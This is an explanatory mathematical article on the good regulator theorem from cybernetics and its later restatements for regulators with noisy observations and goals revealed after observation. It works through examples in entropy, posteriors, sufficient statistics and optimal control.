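# Good regulator theorems with noisy observations and goals revealed after observation

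## The 1970 theorem and the two assumptions that were changed

The good regulator theorem is a result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A regulator chooses an output, based on what it has observed, to influence an outcome. Examples include a thermostat, a pilot, and the part of an animal's brain that keeps its blood warm. The engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), and most people know it only as the claim in that title. Later writers have cited it as a proof that any agent that acts well must carry a model of its world.

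The proof covers a narrower case, a regulator with complete information about the system and a single aim, and its conclusion is about the regulator's outputs. From 2021 on, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, and others after him restated the theorem for regulators that receive only noisy data and for regulators that learn their aim only after deciding what to remember.

### The set-up

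For example, in a house with automatic heating and cooling, the system state S is the weather outside, which is cold on half of all days, mild on a quarter and hot on a quarter. The output R is the setting the controller chooses: heat, off or cool. The outcome Z is how the house feels indoors. S and R together determine Z through a function Conant and Ashby write as ψ, so Z = ψ(R, S). The cooler is weak, so on a mild day nobody would notice whether it was running.

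| Weather (S) | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (1/2) | comfortable | chilly | chilly |
| Mild (1/4) | stuffy | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot (1/4) | stuffy | stuffy | comfortable |

The regulator's behaviour is a policy, P(R|S). The notation P(A|B) means the probability of A among the cases in which B holds. If the controller runs the heat on nine cold days out of ten, then P(heat|cold) = 0.9. A policy gives such a probability for every setting in every kind of weather. When every probability is 0 or 1, the policy is a rule that assigns one setting to each kind of weather.

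Conant and Ashby had larger examples in mind than houses, including an airport control tower and a hunter firing at a passing pheasant. For the hunter, S is the movements of the bird and the gun, R is the variables in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

They consider several tests of whether a regulator is good, including whether every outcome falls within an acceptable set and whether the outcomes have a small enough root-mean-square on some numerical scale. They choose low entropy because it needs no numerical scale, so it works even where outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0 bits, and the weather above has 1.5 bits. However, entropy does not depend on which outcome is the likely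 one. A controller that held the house at 40 degrees every day of the year would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

### What Conant and Ashby claimed and what they proved

Conant and Ashby state in their abstract that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. They conclude that making a model is necessary, and that the living brain, so far as it regulates well and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. At the end of the article, they treat it as settled that the brain models its environment.

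The theorem itself is more modest. The output of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system state, R = h(S). "Optimal" means that no other policy gives a lower H(Z), and "simplest" means only that the regulator does not randomise where it gains nothing by doing so. All deterministic controllers are equally simple by this standard, however many parts they have.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that in each state, every output an optimal regulator ever gives leads to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state s the regulator sometimes gives an output that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂, where z₁ is at least as probable as z₂ over all states. Changing the regulator only in s, so that it produces z₁ slightly more often and z₂ slightly less often, makes these two probabilities more unequal. This lowers the entropy of Z, so the regulator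 was not optimal.

In the house example, suppose the controller chooses well on mild and hot days but tosses a coin between heat and off on cold days. The house is then comfortable with probability 3/4 and chilly with probability 1/4, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If the controller always chooses heat on cold days, the entropy drops to zero.

The second step removes the remaining randomness in the policy, which does not affect H(Z). On a mild day, both off and cool leave the house comfortable, so a controller that tosses a coin between them could use either one on every mild day without changing H(Z). Choosing one setting for each state in this way turns the policy into a mapping from S to R, which is the theorem's conclusion. To simplify the proof, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes. They remark that the general case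 would complicate the proof without essentially affecting it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the article does not prove the claim in its title, even on its own terms, because the proof covers only some good regulators. The objection is correct, since the controller that tosses a coin on mild days is as good as any other and its output is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby concede in their first comment on the theorem that some optimal regulators are not models, but add that these are all unnecessarily complex.

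### How little "a function of S" asks of a model

Even for the regulators the proof covers, it is not obvious that a mapping should be called a model. One optimal rule for the house is to heat when it is cold, switch off when it is mild and cool when it is hot. Anyone who sees the setting can infer the weather. Another rule is to heat when it is cold and cool at all other times. It is just as successful and, in the theorem's sense, just as simple, but the setting no longer shows whether the day is mild or hot.

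In mathematics, an isomorphism is ordinarily a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, which the second rule does not provide. Conant and Ashby admit that there seem to be as many possible definitions of isomorphism as of model, and they adopt one that requires only a function from the system's behaviour to the regulator's, so even a constant function qualifies. If the house were so well insulated that it stayed comfortable in any weather without heating, a controller that always kept the heating off would be optimal and simple, and by this definition it would be a model of the weather.

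In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth criticizes the theorem by considering the opposite extreme, a regulator that returns its input unchanged. The proof gives the regulator S itself as an input, so this identity function satisfies the theorem however complicated the system is. In the house, the regulator would be a cable that carries the word "cold", "mild" or "hot" from a perfect weather gauge to a heating unit wired to respond correctly to each word. The cable's output is a function of the weather and the house is always comfortable, but the cable doesn't work anything out. Wentworth argues that making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from some information about them, and that the 1970 claim is false in that sense. He suggests that the 1970 article may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

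The philosopher Thobani (2024) reaches a similar view in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, which covers both the theorem and the internal model principle, a related result about controllers that Francis and Wonham published in 1976. He argues that the definition of "internal model" in both is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model, so neither result is even evidence that such models are necessary. In his view, the problem is that the definitions don't require a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target system. The cable and the glued switch support his argument about the 1970 theorem, which counts both as models although neither predicts anything.

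### Full sight of the system, and one aim

The cable succeeds because of the first of the two assumptions that later work removed. Conant and Ashby let the regulator have any policy P(R|S), so it can behave differently in each state of the system. Only a regulator that receives S, or an input from which it can work out S exactly, has that freedom. Wentworth objects that they first describe a problem in which the regulator has some other input, then solve this easier one without mentioning the difference.

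They also considered where a regulator's information comes from. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the cow's blood has cooled. The skin senses cold air directly, so the nervous system can react before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby argue that only the second kind of regulation, which draws on the cause of the disturbance, can reduce H(Z) to zero. However, the regulator's inputs do not appear in the proof, and they take this to mean that the theorem applies equally to both kinds.

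Most regulators have to work from an observation X, data about S that may be noisy or incomplete. Suppose the controller in the house has only a sensor that reads "low" on every cold day, "high" on every hot day, and either one with equal probability on mild days. The best available policy is to heat on "low" and cool on "high", which leaves the house comfortable on seven days in eight and stuffy on the other, an outcome entropy of 0.54 bits. On mild days this optimal controller sometimes heats and sometimes cools, with different outcomes, so its output is not a function of S. It cannot change what it does on mild days alone, because a "low" reading also comes on cold days, when it should heat. The first step of the 1970 proof therefore fails here.

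Instead of S itself, the controller has a posterior P(S|X=x), the probability distribution over system states given the observation. After a "low" reading, cold has probability 4/5 and mild has 1/5. After a "high" reading, mild has probability 1/3 and hot has 2/3. The mutual information I(S;X) is the average number of bits by which the observation reduces the entropy of S. The sensor reduces this entropy from 1.5 bits to an average of 0.80, so its readings provide 0.70 bits about the weather, compared with 1.5 for a perfect gauge.

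A sufficient statistic is a summary of X that keeps all the information in X about S, so the posterior given the summary is the same as the posterior given X. Suppose the sensor also flashes a red or green light at random. The reading without the light is then a sufficient statistic, because the colour is unrelated to the weather. It is also minimal, meaning that it groups together exactly those observations that have the same posterior. The reading together with the colour is sufficient but not minimal.

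The second restriction concerns the aim. In the 1970 theorem, the function ψ and the entropy test are fixed before the regulator acts, and the regulator never has to store information for later use. A controller that only has to keep this house comfortable doesn't need to tell mild days from hot ones, because cooling works for both. Suppose its job might instead be to water the garden, which needs more water on a hot day than on a mild one, and it learns which job it has only after it can no longer read the weather gauge. It would then have to remember whether the day was hot or mild, which it never needed to do for comfort alone. When there is only one aim, no theorem of this kind can show that a regulator must keep more information about the system than that aim requires.

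### Who reopened the question

In a 2016 blog post, well before anyone repaired the theorem, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that he had got stuck on Conant and Ashby's article. He complained that they used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not state their hypotheses and conclusion clearly, and he offered his own guess at the theorem's core. Both revised theorems come from Wentworth's post of 9 February 2021 on the forum LessWrong.

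In November 2024 Alfred Harwood published a plain explanation of the original proof, without Wentworth's additions, for readers who had been unable to follow the 1970 article. His follow-up of 4 January 2025, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, covers imperfect observation and also lets chance affect the outcome Z, which Conant and Ashby had made a deterministic function of R and S. Later in 2025, Virgo and colleagues kept the slogan but changed the meaning of "model". Under their definition, an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any regulator that succeeds, although those beliefs may be trivial.

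Wentworth replaces low entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to the regulator. His one-stage theorem concerns a regulator that receives X and acts at once. He aims to show that if it is optimal and has no needless variation in its behaviour, its output depends on X only through the posterior. Such a regulator behaves as if it computed the posterior and then discarded the data, but it need not contain any such step. In his two-stage theorem, nicknamed the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, the regulator stores a summary M of the observation and only afterwards receives the further information Y that determines which decision problem, or game, it faces. Wentworth aims to show that if M is as small as optimal play allows, and the possible games are varied enough, then M must be the posterior in some encoding. He intends this as a claim about what the regulator must contain,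 which the 1970 proof did not establish.

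## A regulator that sees the system through noisy data

In the one-stage problem, the regulator receives an observation X and gives an output R, and the outcome Z then follows from R and the system state S. The product of four probability distributions describes the whole situation:

P(x, s, r, z) = P(x) · P(s|x) · P(r|x) · P(z|s, r)

P(x) is how often each observation occurs, P(s|x) is the posterior, and P(r|x) is the policy, the only factor the regulator controls. P(z|s, r) replaces the function ψ in the 1970 theorem and allows the outcome to be random. For example, heating on a cold day might make the house comfortable only nine times in ten.

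The policy depends on x alone, so R and S are independent given X. This means the regulator's only information about the system is its observation. If the house controller had a second thermometer, its readings would be part of X. The last factor does not contain x, so the outcome depends on the observation only through S and R. If a red light on the sensor annoyed the residents, it would affect how the house feels, so S would have to include it.

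In diagrams where arrows show what influences what, the arrow between S and X can point either way without affecting the proof. A weather sensor suggests an arrow from S to X, because the weather causes the reading. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood draws it from X to S. He treats X as the part of the environment that the regulator can see, and S depends on X and on other things that the regulator cannot see. For example, the system might be a string of ten bits of which the regulator sees the first five. Both directions give the same joint distribution, since P(x)P(s|x) = P(s)P(x|s), and the proof needs only that R and S are independent given X. The direction would matter for predicting what happens to S if somebody changes X by hand, but the regulator never does that.

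### Why the best output depends only on the posterior

Wentworth judges the regulator by expected utility. Let u(z) be the value of outcome z. The value of giving output r in state s is the average over the outcomes that might follow:

v(r, s) = Σ u(z) P(z|s, r), summed over z

The regulator does not know s. After observation x, the value of output r is therefore a further average, this time over the posterior:

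V(r, x) = Σ v(r, s) P(s|x), summed over s

The expected utility of a policy is the sum of P(x) P(r|x) V(r, x) over all observations x and outputs r. The probabilities P(r|x) for one observation appear only in the terms for that observation, so the regulator can maximise the terms for each x separately. For each x, it gives only outputs r that maximise V(r, x).

In the noisy-sensor house example, suppose a comfortable house is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. After a "low" reading, heating is worth 4/5, the posterior probability of a cold day, while either leaving the system off or cooling is worth 1/5. After a "high" reading, cooling is worth 1, leaving the system off is worth 1/3, and heating is worth 0. The controller can work out the best response to "low" without considering what it does on "high".

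The observation x enters V(r, x) only through the posterior P(s|x). If two observations give the same posterior, every output has the same value after both, so the same outputs are best. An optimal regulator must give the same output after both if one is strictly best, but if several tie, it could give a different one after each observation. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth counts this variation as unnecessary complexity, in Conant and Ashby's sense. It follows that the policy of every optimal regulator without this complexity is a function of the posterior, which is his one-stage theorem.

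This version of the theorem still lets a regulator choose randomly between tied outputs, provided it uses the same probabilities after every observation that has the same posterior. Harwood's restatement also removes this randomness, so that each posterior has a single output.

Sometimes X determines S exactly. Suppose the house controller receives photographs of the sky and the street that clearly show whether the day is cold, mild or hot. After any photograph of a cold day, the posterior puts probability 1 on "cold". The posterior then contains the same information as S, and the theorem reduces to Conant and Ashby's 1970 conclusion, R = h(S). Wentworth thinks they intended this case, and he notes that their entropy proof also works for it.

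The conclusion is less trivial than when the regulator received S itself, because many different photographs show a cold day and the controller must respond to all of them in the same way. A cable that passed each photograph to a heating unit that could interpret it might keep the house comfortable, but the cable's output would vary between photographs of the same weather, so it would not be simple in the theorem's sense.

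### Two readings of a hidden state

As a smaller example, let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability. S could indicate whether a machine part is sound (0) or cracked (1). The observation X is a pair of test readings, each correct with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent.

Both readings are 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 when the part is sound and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 when it is cracked. The observation 00 therefore occurs with probability 0.34, and the probability of a crack given 00 is 0.02/0.34 = 0.059. The same calculation for the other observations gives this table.

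| Observation (X) | Probability of the observation | Posterior probability that S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.34 | 0.059 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.941 |

The order of the readings does not affect the posterior, so the number of 1s is a sufficient statistic. It is also minimal, because each of its three values gives a different posterior.

Suppose the regulator has to guess S and gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It should guess 0 after 00 and 1 after 11. After 01 or 10, either guess is right half the time. The best possible success rate is 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8.

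A regulator that repeats the first reading and ignores the second is also right with probability 0.8, which is optimal. However, it guesses 0 after 01 and 1 after 10, which have the same posterior. Its output is therefore not a function of the posterior, and the theorem excludes it for needless variation. The remaining deterministic rules are "guess 1 only if both readings are 1" and "guess 1 if either reading is 1", and both need the second reading. By any ordinary standard, the regulator that uses one reading is simpler than the ones that are simplest by the theorem's standard. That standard only concerns how outputs vary across observations that are equivalent for the task.

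### How much of the posterior a single goal needs

Suppose the regulator can buy a ticket that costs c and pays 1 if there is a crack (S = 1). If the posterior probability of a crack is p, the expected profit is p − c, so the regulator should buy the ticket when p is above c and refuse it when p is below c.

| Price of the ticket (c) | Observations after which the regulator buys | Expected gain |
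|---|---|---|
| below 0.059 | all of them | 0.5 − c |
| between 0.059 and 0.5 | 01, 10 and 11 | 0.48 − 0.66c |
| between 0.5 and 0.941 | 11 | 0.32 − 0.34c |
| above 0.941 | none | 0 |

At a price of 0.3, the regulator only has to know whether the posterior is above or below 0.3. The probability of a crack is 0.5 after 01 and 0.941 after 11, but the regulator should act the same way in both cases. It can play this game perfectly with an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1. At a price of 0.6, it can do so with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. At a price of 0.97, it does not need the tests.

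The theorem holds for both gates, because their outputs are functions of the posterior, but nobody could work out the posterior from the output. The best rule also depends only weakly on the quality of the tests. If each reading were correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, the posterior after 00 would fall from 0.059 to 0.012, and the best rule at a price of 0.3 would still be the OR gate. Someone with a perfect record of purchases therefore could not tell which kind of test the regulator had, or what probabilities it assigned, if it assigned any.

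The same thing happens with more than two states. The expected value of each output is linear in the posterior probabilities, so the set of posteriors for which a given output is best has flat boundaries. A regulator with two outputs and one fixed goal never has to distinguish more than two sets of posteriors, however many states the system has.

Some single goals do need more. Suppose the regulator must name a number r, and its loss is (S − r)², the square of its error. The expected loss after observation x is

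E[(S − r)²|x] = (m − r)² + Var(S|x)

where m is the mean of S under the posterior and Var(S|x) is the variance, which the regulator cannot change. The best output is r = m. In the example with two tests, the mean of S is the probability that S = 1, so the best outputs are 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941, and this one goal makes the regulator distinguish all three posteriors.

That follows from S having only two values. If the weather were −1 for cold, 0 for mild and 1 for hot, certainty that the day is mild and an even chance of cold or hot would both have a mean of 0, so a regulator with squared loss would respond to them identically. Whether a fixed goal requires the full posterior thus depends on the goal and the system, and the one-stage theorem does not guarantee that the full posterior is needed.

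### The same idea in control theory

The set-up leaves out time. A commenter on Harwood's post objected that its regulator has no way of knowing Z, whereas a room thermostat responds to the temperature that its own heating has helped to produce. Harwood answered that one could imagine a system that repeats at every time step without memory of the previous outcome, and described the set-up as a toy model. Control theorists had long worked on the harder problem, in which each output changes the state the controller faces next. Papers on it from 1965 include *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* and Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*.

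*Problems with Partial Information*, a chapter from a course on optimal control, proves that the posterior is enough to choose the best control in such problems. At each step the controller has a record of all past measurements and controls. The objective is to minimise the expected total cost over a fixed number of steps. The record grows with time, so a policy that assigned a control to every possible record would be enormous.

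The proof works backwards from the final step, where the expected cost is an average over the possible states and so depends on the record only through the posterior. One step earlier, the controller has to consider the immediate cost of each control and the expected cost of everything afterwards. The immediate cost is again an average over the posterior. The later cost depends only on the next posterior, which follows by Bayes' rule from the current posterior, the control and the new measurement. The current posterior and the control also determine the probability of each new measurement, so the expected total cost is a function of those two alone. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The proof requires the noise in each new measurement to be independent of the past, given the current state, the latest control and the latest disturbance.

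The two test readings can be processed one at a time. After a first reading of 0, the probability of a crack is 0.2. If the second reading is also 0, Bayes' rule gives (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.059, the same as before. The second calculation uses the updated probability of a crack and the new reading, so the first reading is no longer needed.

The result lets an engineer build an optimal controller from two parts, an estimator that updates the posterior and an actuator that chooses a control from it. *Problems with Partial Information* adds two caveats. First, the posterior may take more space to describe than the record of measurements when the state can be any real number, because it is then a distribution over the real numbers. Second, the two parts cannot always be designed separately, because a control can affect what the controller learns next. It may be worth steering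 the system temporarily into a region where the measurements are better, even if the immediate result is worse. In Wentworth's one-stage problem, the regulator has no reason to do this because it acts only once.

Other work in this field replaces the state with the posterior. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, the state space is the set of all probability distributions over the system's states. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows that, when a finite number of decisions remain, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities. The ticket is the simplest case. Its best payoff is zero when p is below the price c and p − c when p is above it, so the graph is two straight lines that meet at p = c.

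The one-stage theorem covers only the last step of the backward proof, but it applies to every optimal regulator that has no needless variation, whereas the control-theory result is only that some optimal controller uses the posterior alone. The simplicity condition accounts for this difference. For example, repeating the first of two test readings is optimal, and control theory allows it, but the simplicity condition excludes it.

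The best-known solvable case is the linear-quadratic one. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the measurements are a linear function of the state, each with normally distributed noise added. The cost is quadratic in the state and the control. *Optimal Control for State-Space Models*, a textbook treatment, shows that the optimal control is −M·x̂, where x̂ is the mean of the state given the measurements and M is the matrix that would be optimal if the controller could see the state perfectly. The controller acts as if its estimate were exactly right, a property known as certainty equivalence. M depends on the costs but not on the amount of noise, and the Kalman filter, which updates x̂, depends on the noise but not on the costs, so an engineer can design them separately.

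In the linear-quadratic problem, the posterior is a normal distribution whose covariance (its spread in every direction) does not depend on the measurements, so the engineer can calculate it in advance. Only the mean varies with the observation, so a controller that has the mean has all the information about the state that the measurements provide. M does not use the covariance because the cost is quadratic, just as the best guess under squared loss did not use the variance. With another cost function, the Kalman filter would remain the same, but the rule that turns x̂ into a control would in general have no simple relation to the rule for a visible state.

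From this, the same textbook draws a "general cybernetic principle" that when a controller has only noisy measurements, the state that matters for control is the conditional distribution of the original state given those measurements. The backward proof supports the claim that this distribution is sufficient, but the OR gate shows that a particular controller may need much less.

### Minimising entropy instead

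Wentworth wrote that he was not sure whether his one-stage result also held for minimum entropy, the measure of success used in the 1970 theorem. He considered minimizing entropy a qualitatively different problem.

Minimizing entropy does not split into a separate problem for each observation. Let Z = S XOR R, so Z is 0 when R equals S and 1 when they differ. Suppose S is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the regulator sees S perfectly. The regulator has four deterministic rules for choosing R.

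| Output when S = 0 | Output when S = 1 | Outcome Z | Entropy H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally often | 1 bit |
| 0 | 1 | always 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0 | always 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 0, equally often | 1 bit |

The regulator's best output when S = 1 is whichever of 0 and 1 it does not give when S = 0. The state S = 1 alone does not determine the best output, because either output makes the outcome certain in that state, and the entropy arises only from mixing the outcomes of the two states. With a utility of 1 for Z = 0 instead, the best output when S = 1 would be 1 whatever the regulator did when S = 0.

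Wentworth thought this made the problem resemble problems in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Harwood found that no such difficulty arises. He assumes the same joint distribution as in the utility version and calls a regulator good if it achieves the lowest possible H(Z) without unnecessary complexity. He proves that a good regulator's output is a function of the posterior.

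His proof uses the fact that entropy is concave, meaning that mixing two distributions never gives an entropy below the average of their separate entropies. Suppose that after some observation x₀ the regulator gives output a with probability q and output b otherwise. Let A be the overall distribution of Z if the regulator always gave a after x₀ and behaved as before after every other observation, and let B be the corresponding distribution for b. The actual distribution of Z is qA + (1 − q)B, and concavity gives

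H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ q·H(A) + (1 − q)·H(B)

If q is neither 0 nor 1, the two sides are equal only when A and B are the same distribution. The right-hand side is an average of H(A) and H(B), so it is at least the smaller of the two. If A and B differ, the regulator can therefore achieve strictly lower entropy by always giving the output that leads to the lower entropy. This holds even when H(A) and H(B) are equal, since the mixture then has higher entropy than either, and the regulator can always give either output. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between outputs that lead to the same distribution of outcomes, and it could do equally well without randomising. With three or more outputs, the same argument applies to any two of them while the probabilities of the others stay fixed.

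The next step is to show that observations with equal posteriors get the same output. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, and the regulator gives a after x₁ and b after x₂. The posterior and the output determine the distribution of Z, so a given output leads to the same distribution after either observation. The regulator is therefore equivalent to one that receives the single observation "x₁ or x₂" and gives a with probability P(x₁)/(P(x₁) + P(x₂)) and b otherwise. The argument about randomising then applies. If a and b lead to different distributions of outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always giving the same one of them, and if they lead to the same distribution, it doesn't need both.

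A variation on the two tests shows the size of the effect. The regulator can output 0 or 1, and the outcome is then "match" or "mismatch" depending on whether its output equals S. It can instead sound an alarm, and the outcome is then "alarm" whatever S is. Suppose it outputs 0 after 00 and 1 after 11.

| Output after 01 | Output after 10 | Entropy H(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | alarm | 1.13 bits |
| alarm | alarm | 1.12 bits |
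| 0 | 0 | 0.72 bits |

Treating 01 and 10 differently is worse than either consistent policy. But the best regulator sounds the alarm after every observation, and its outcome has zero entropy. It is good and simple by Harwood's definition, but its output is a function of the posterior only trivially, because it is constant. Harwood acknowledges that in some set-ups a good regulator will give the same output for every observation.

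Unlike the 1970 proof, his does not require all optimal policies to produce the same distribution of outcomes. His post originally listed a deterministic outcome as an assumption, but he later corrected this because the proof never uses it.

In the expected-utility version of the one-stage theorem, the best output for a given posterior depends only on the posterior, the utility function and P(z|s, r). In the minimum-entropy version, it also depends on the regulator's outputs for other posteriors. In the XOR example, when the regulator is certain that S = 1, the best output may be 0 or 1, depending on its output when S = 0. Minimizing entropy therefore requires comparing whole policies. With two outputs and four possible pairs of test readings, there are 16 deterministic rules to compare, and Harwood's result reduces these to 8 because 01 and 10 must get the same output.

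### Converting utility into entropy

In the discussion below his post, Wentworth defended the 1970 choice of entropy by arguing that one can turn a utility problem into an entropy problem. One first shifts the utility U so that it is always negative, which leaves the best policy unchanged. For each value of U, one then generates a list of coin flips whose entropy is −U bits. For example, an outcome with a utility of −2 gets two fair coin flips. Wentworth claimed that minimising the entropy of the list is then equivalent to maximising expected utility.

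Another commenter noticed that this leaves out a term. The list also contains information about which outcome occurred, and uncertainty about the outcome adds to the list's entropy. Suppose one policy always gives a utility of −2, while another gives −1 or −2.8 with equal probability, an average of −1.9. The first policy's list has an entropy of 2 bits. The second's has 2.9 bits, 1.9 from the coins and 1 from the uncertainty about which utility occurred. Minimising entropy would therefore select the first policy, even though the second has the higher expected utility.

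In the corrected construction, the coins for outcome z have an entropy of −m·U(z) + log₂ p(z) − c, where p(z) is the probability of that outcome and m and c are constants, with m positive. The average of log₂ p(z) is −H(Z), which cancels the extra term, so minimising the total entropy does maximise expected utility. But p(z) depends on the regulator's policy, so the coins would have to change whenever the policy changed. This is therefore no longer an entropy problem with a fixed P(z|s, r), the kind that Harwood's theorem covers. The commenter also noted that the entropy of the coins cannot be negative, which may restrict which problems the construction works for.

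An approximate conversion avoids both difficulties. Multiplying every utility in Wentworth's original construction by a large number m, and also recording the outcome in the list, gives the list an entropy of H(Z) − m·E[U]. The unwanted term H(Z) is at most log₂ of the number of outcomes, so the policy with the lowest entropy falls short of the best expected utility by at most that amount divided by m. Wentworth conceded that Conant and Ashby's proof does not work with coin flips in the outcome, because it requires Z to be a deterministic function of R and S, but Harwood's proof does not require this.

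## When the goal is revealed after the observation

The house controller has to remember more about the weather if it might have to water the garden. If its only job is comfort, it can store one of two marks, "cold" or "not cold", which takes 1 bit because half of all days are cold. If it might be given either job, it needs three marks and 1.5 bits. That is the full entropy of the weather, so two possible jobs are enough to make it keep everything a perfect gauge showed. Wentworth's two-stage theorem extends this reasoning to noisy observations and to any sufficiently varied set of jobs.

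### Two rounds of information

In the first round the regulator receives the observation X and stores a memory M, and from then on it has no access to X. In the second round it receives Y, which determines the game, and it chooses its output R from M and Y. The outcome Z depends on R, the system state S and the game. The joint distribution is

P(x, s, y, m, r, z) = P(x) · P(s|x) · P(y) · P(m|x) · P(r|m, y) · P(z|r, s, y)

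The regulator controls two of these factors. P(m|x) is its rule for what to remember, and P(r|m, y) is its rule for choosing an output from the memory once the game is revealed. Since x does not appear in P(r|m, y), the observation can affect the output only through M. Wentworth calls M the "model", anticipating the conclusion he wants to prove.

In the one-stage problem, a theorem can only describe how outputs depend on inputs. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood calls the 1970 theorem, Wentworth's one-stage version and his own minimum-entropy version behavioural for this reason. M is a variable inside the regulator, so a result about M also describes something internal, although the set-up assumes that the regulator has such a store.

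The last factor, P(z|r, s, y), does not contain x either, so the outcome of every game depends on the system and never directly on the data. In the discussion of his post, Wentworth suggested a machine learning example in which X is a neural network's training data and S is whatever the network has to predict. M is then the network's weights, and Y includes the new input that it has to label. If a test instead reused the training examples and scored the network against the recorded labels, including any mistakes, the outcome would depend on X directly. Memorising individual examples would then improve the score, even where they showed nothing further about S.

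The factor P(y) means that the game Y is independent of both the observation X and the system S. The proof also works under the weaker condition that Y is independent of X given S, with P(y|s) in place of P(y). Y can then provide evidence about the system as well as a goal, as a new input to a neural network often does.

The condition matters because Y could otherwise change what the stored data imply about the state. In the example with two test readings of a machine part, the observations 01 and 10 both leave the probability of a crack at 0.5. Suppose Y includes a message that the first reading was correct. A regulator that stored 01 can then conclude that the part is sound, and one that stored 10 can conclude that it is cracked. A regulator that stored only the probability 0.5 cannot use the message. Even given the state of the part, this message depends on X, because the first reading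 of a cracked part is correct only if it is 1.

### The four conditions

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* lists four conditions under which a regulator must use a model internally. The first two are that the regulator plays optimally, meaning it achieves the highest possible expected utility, and that information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator must keep something from the first round until it decides.

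The third condition is that the regulator uses a memory M with the least information among all those that allow optimal play. A convenient measure of this information is the entropy H(M), the average number of bits needed to store M. The regulator never gives up expected utility to save bits.

The fourth condition is a rich set of games. For any two observations with different posteriors, the best output must differ in at least one game. The game can be different for different pairs.

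Richness requires that differences in the posterior change what the regulator should do. A reader who summarised the theorem in the discussion first wrote that every aspect of S has to be important for the task, and Wentworth replied that S can affect the outcome without affecting the best play. For example, if a cracked part costs its owner a fixed sum whatever the regulator does, the regulator has no reason to remember anything about the crack.

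### The proof

Wentworth first assumes that there is only one optimal way to play, so that each observation and game have a single best output. Every observation and every game under consideration must also have a positive probability. After observation x, the value of output r in game y is

V(r, x, y) = Σ P(s|x) u(z) P(z|r, s, y), summed over s and z

A strategy lists the regulator's output for each game after one observation. The expected utility is the sum of P(x) P(y) P(r|x, y) V(r, x, y) over all observations x, games y and outputs r. Each pair of x and y has its own terms, so a regulator with unlimited memory would choose the best output for each pair separately. The proof shows how much memory a regulator needs to do equally well.

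**Equal posteriors give equal strategies.** If x and x′ have the same posterior, the best output in each game is the same after both. The proof repeats the argument of the one-stage theorem for each game.

**Different posteriors give different strategies.** If x and x′ have different posteriors, richness guarantees a game in which their best outputs differ, so their lists of outputs differ. The complete strategy therefore determines the posterior it came from.

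**The memory must separate different posteriors.** Suppose x and x′ have different posteriors but sometimes lead to the same memory value m. Let y be a game in which the best output after x differs from the best output after x′. The regulator chooses its output using only m and y, so it acts the same way whether it observed x or x′. It therefore sometimes chooses a suboptimal output after at least one of them. A regulator that stored different values for x and x′ would get higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator is optimal.

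**A minimal memory merges observations with equal posteriors.** Let T be a label for the posterior that the observation produces. Since M separates different posteriors, T is a function of M, so H(M) ≥ H(T). A regulator that stores only T can play optimally, because the same strategies are optimal whenever the posteriors are equal. The smallest entropy that allows optimal play is therefore H(T). M reaches this minimum only if it contains no information beyond T, so two observations with the same posterior must produce the same memory value.

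The last two steps together give the theorem:

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′)

M is a minimal sufficient statistic for S, in the sense of the first section. Wentworth describes M as isomorphic to the posterior, meaning that the memory values and the possible posteriors correspond one to one. The theorem determines which observations share a memory value, but not how the values are labeled.

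Wentworth says that the conclusion still holds without the assumption of a single best output, although the proof then has to keep track of sets of optimal strategies. Richness needs a careful reading in that case, because two posteriors can have different sets of best outputs and still share a best output. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the part is cracked costs exactly 0.5. After 00 the regulator should refuse it, after 11 it should buy, and after 01 or 10 both choices are equally good. The set of best outputs is different for each of the three posteriors, but a regulator with only two memory values can still play this game perfectly by remembering the first reading. When there are ties, a game therefore separates two posteriors only if no output is best for both. With that definition, the argument for separation works as before, and in the last step the regulator picks one of the tied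 strategies for each posterior.

The proof also assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values. In the discussion, Wentworth said that taking limits can extend the proof to other cases, provided that the notion of minimal information stays consistent. The extension must treat entropy carefully, because a variable that can take any real value may need infinitely many bits to store exactly.

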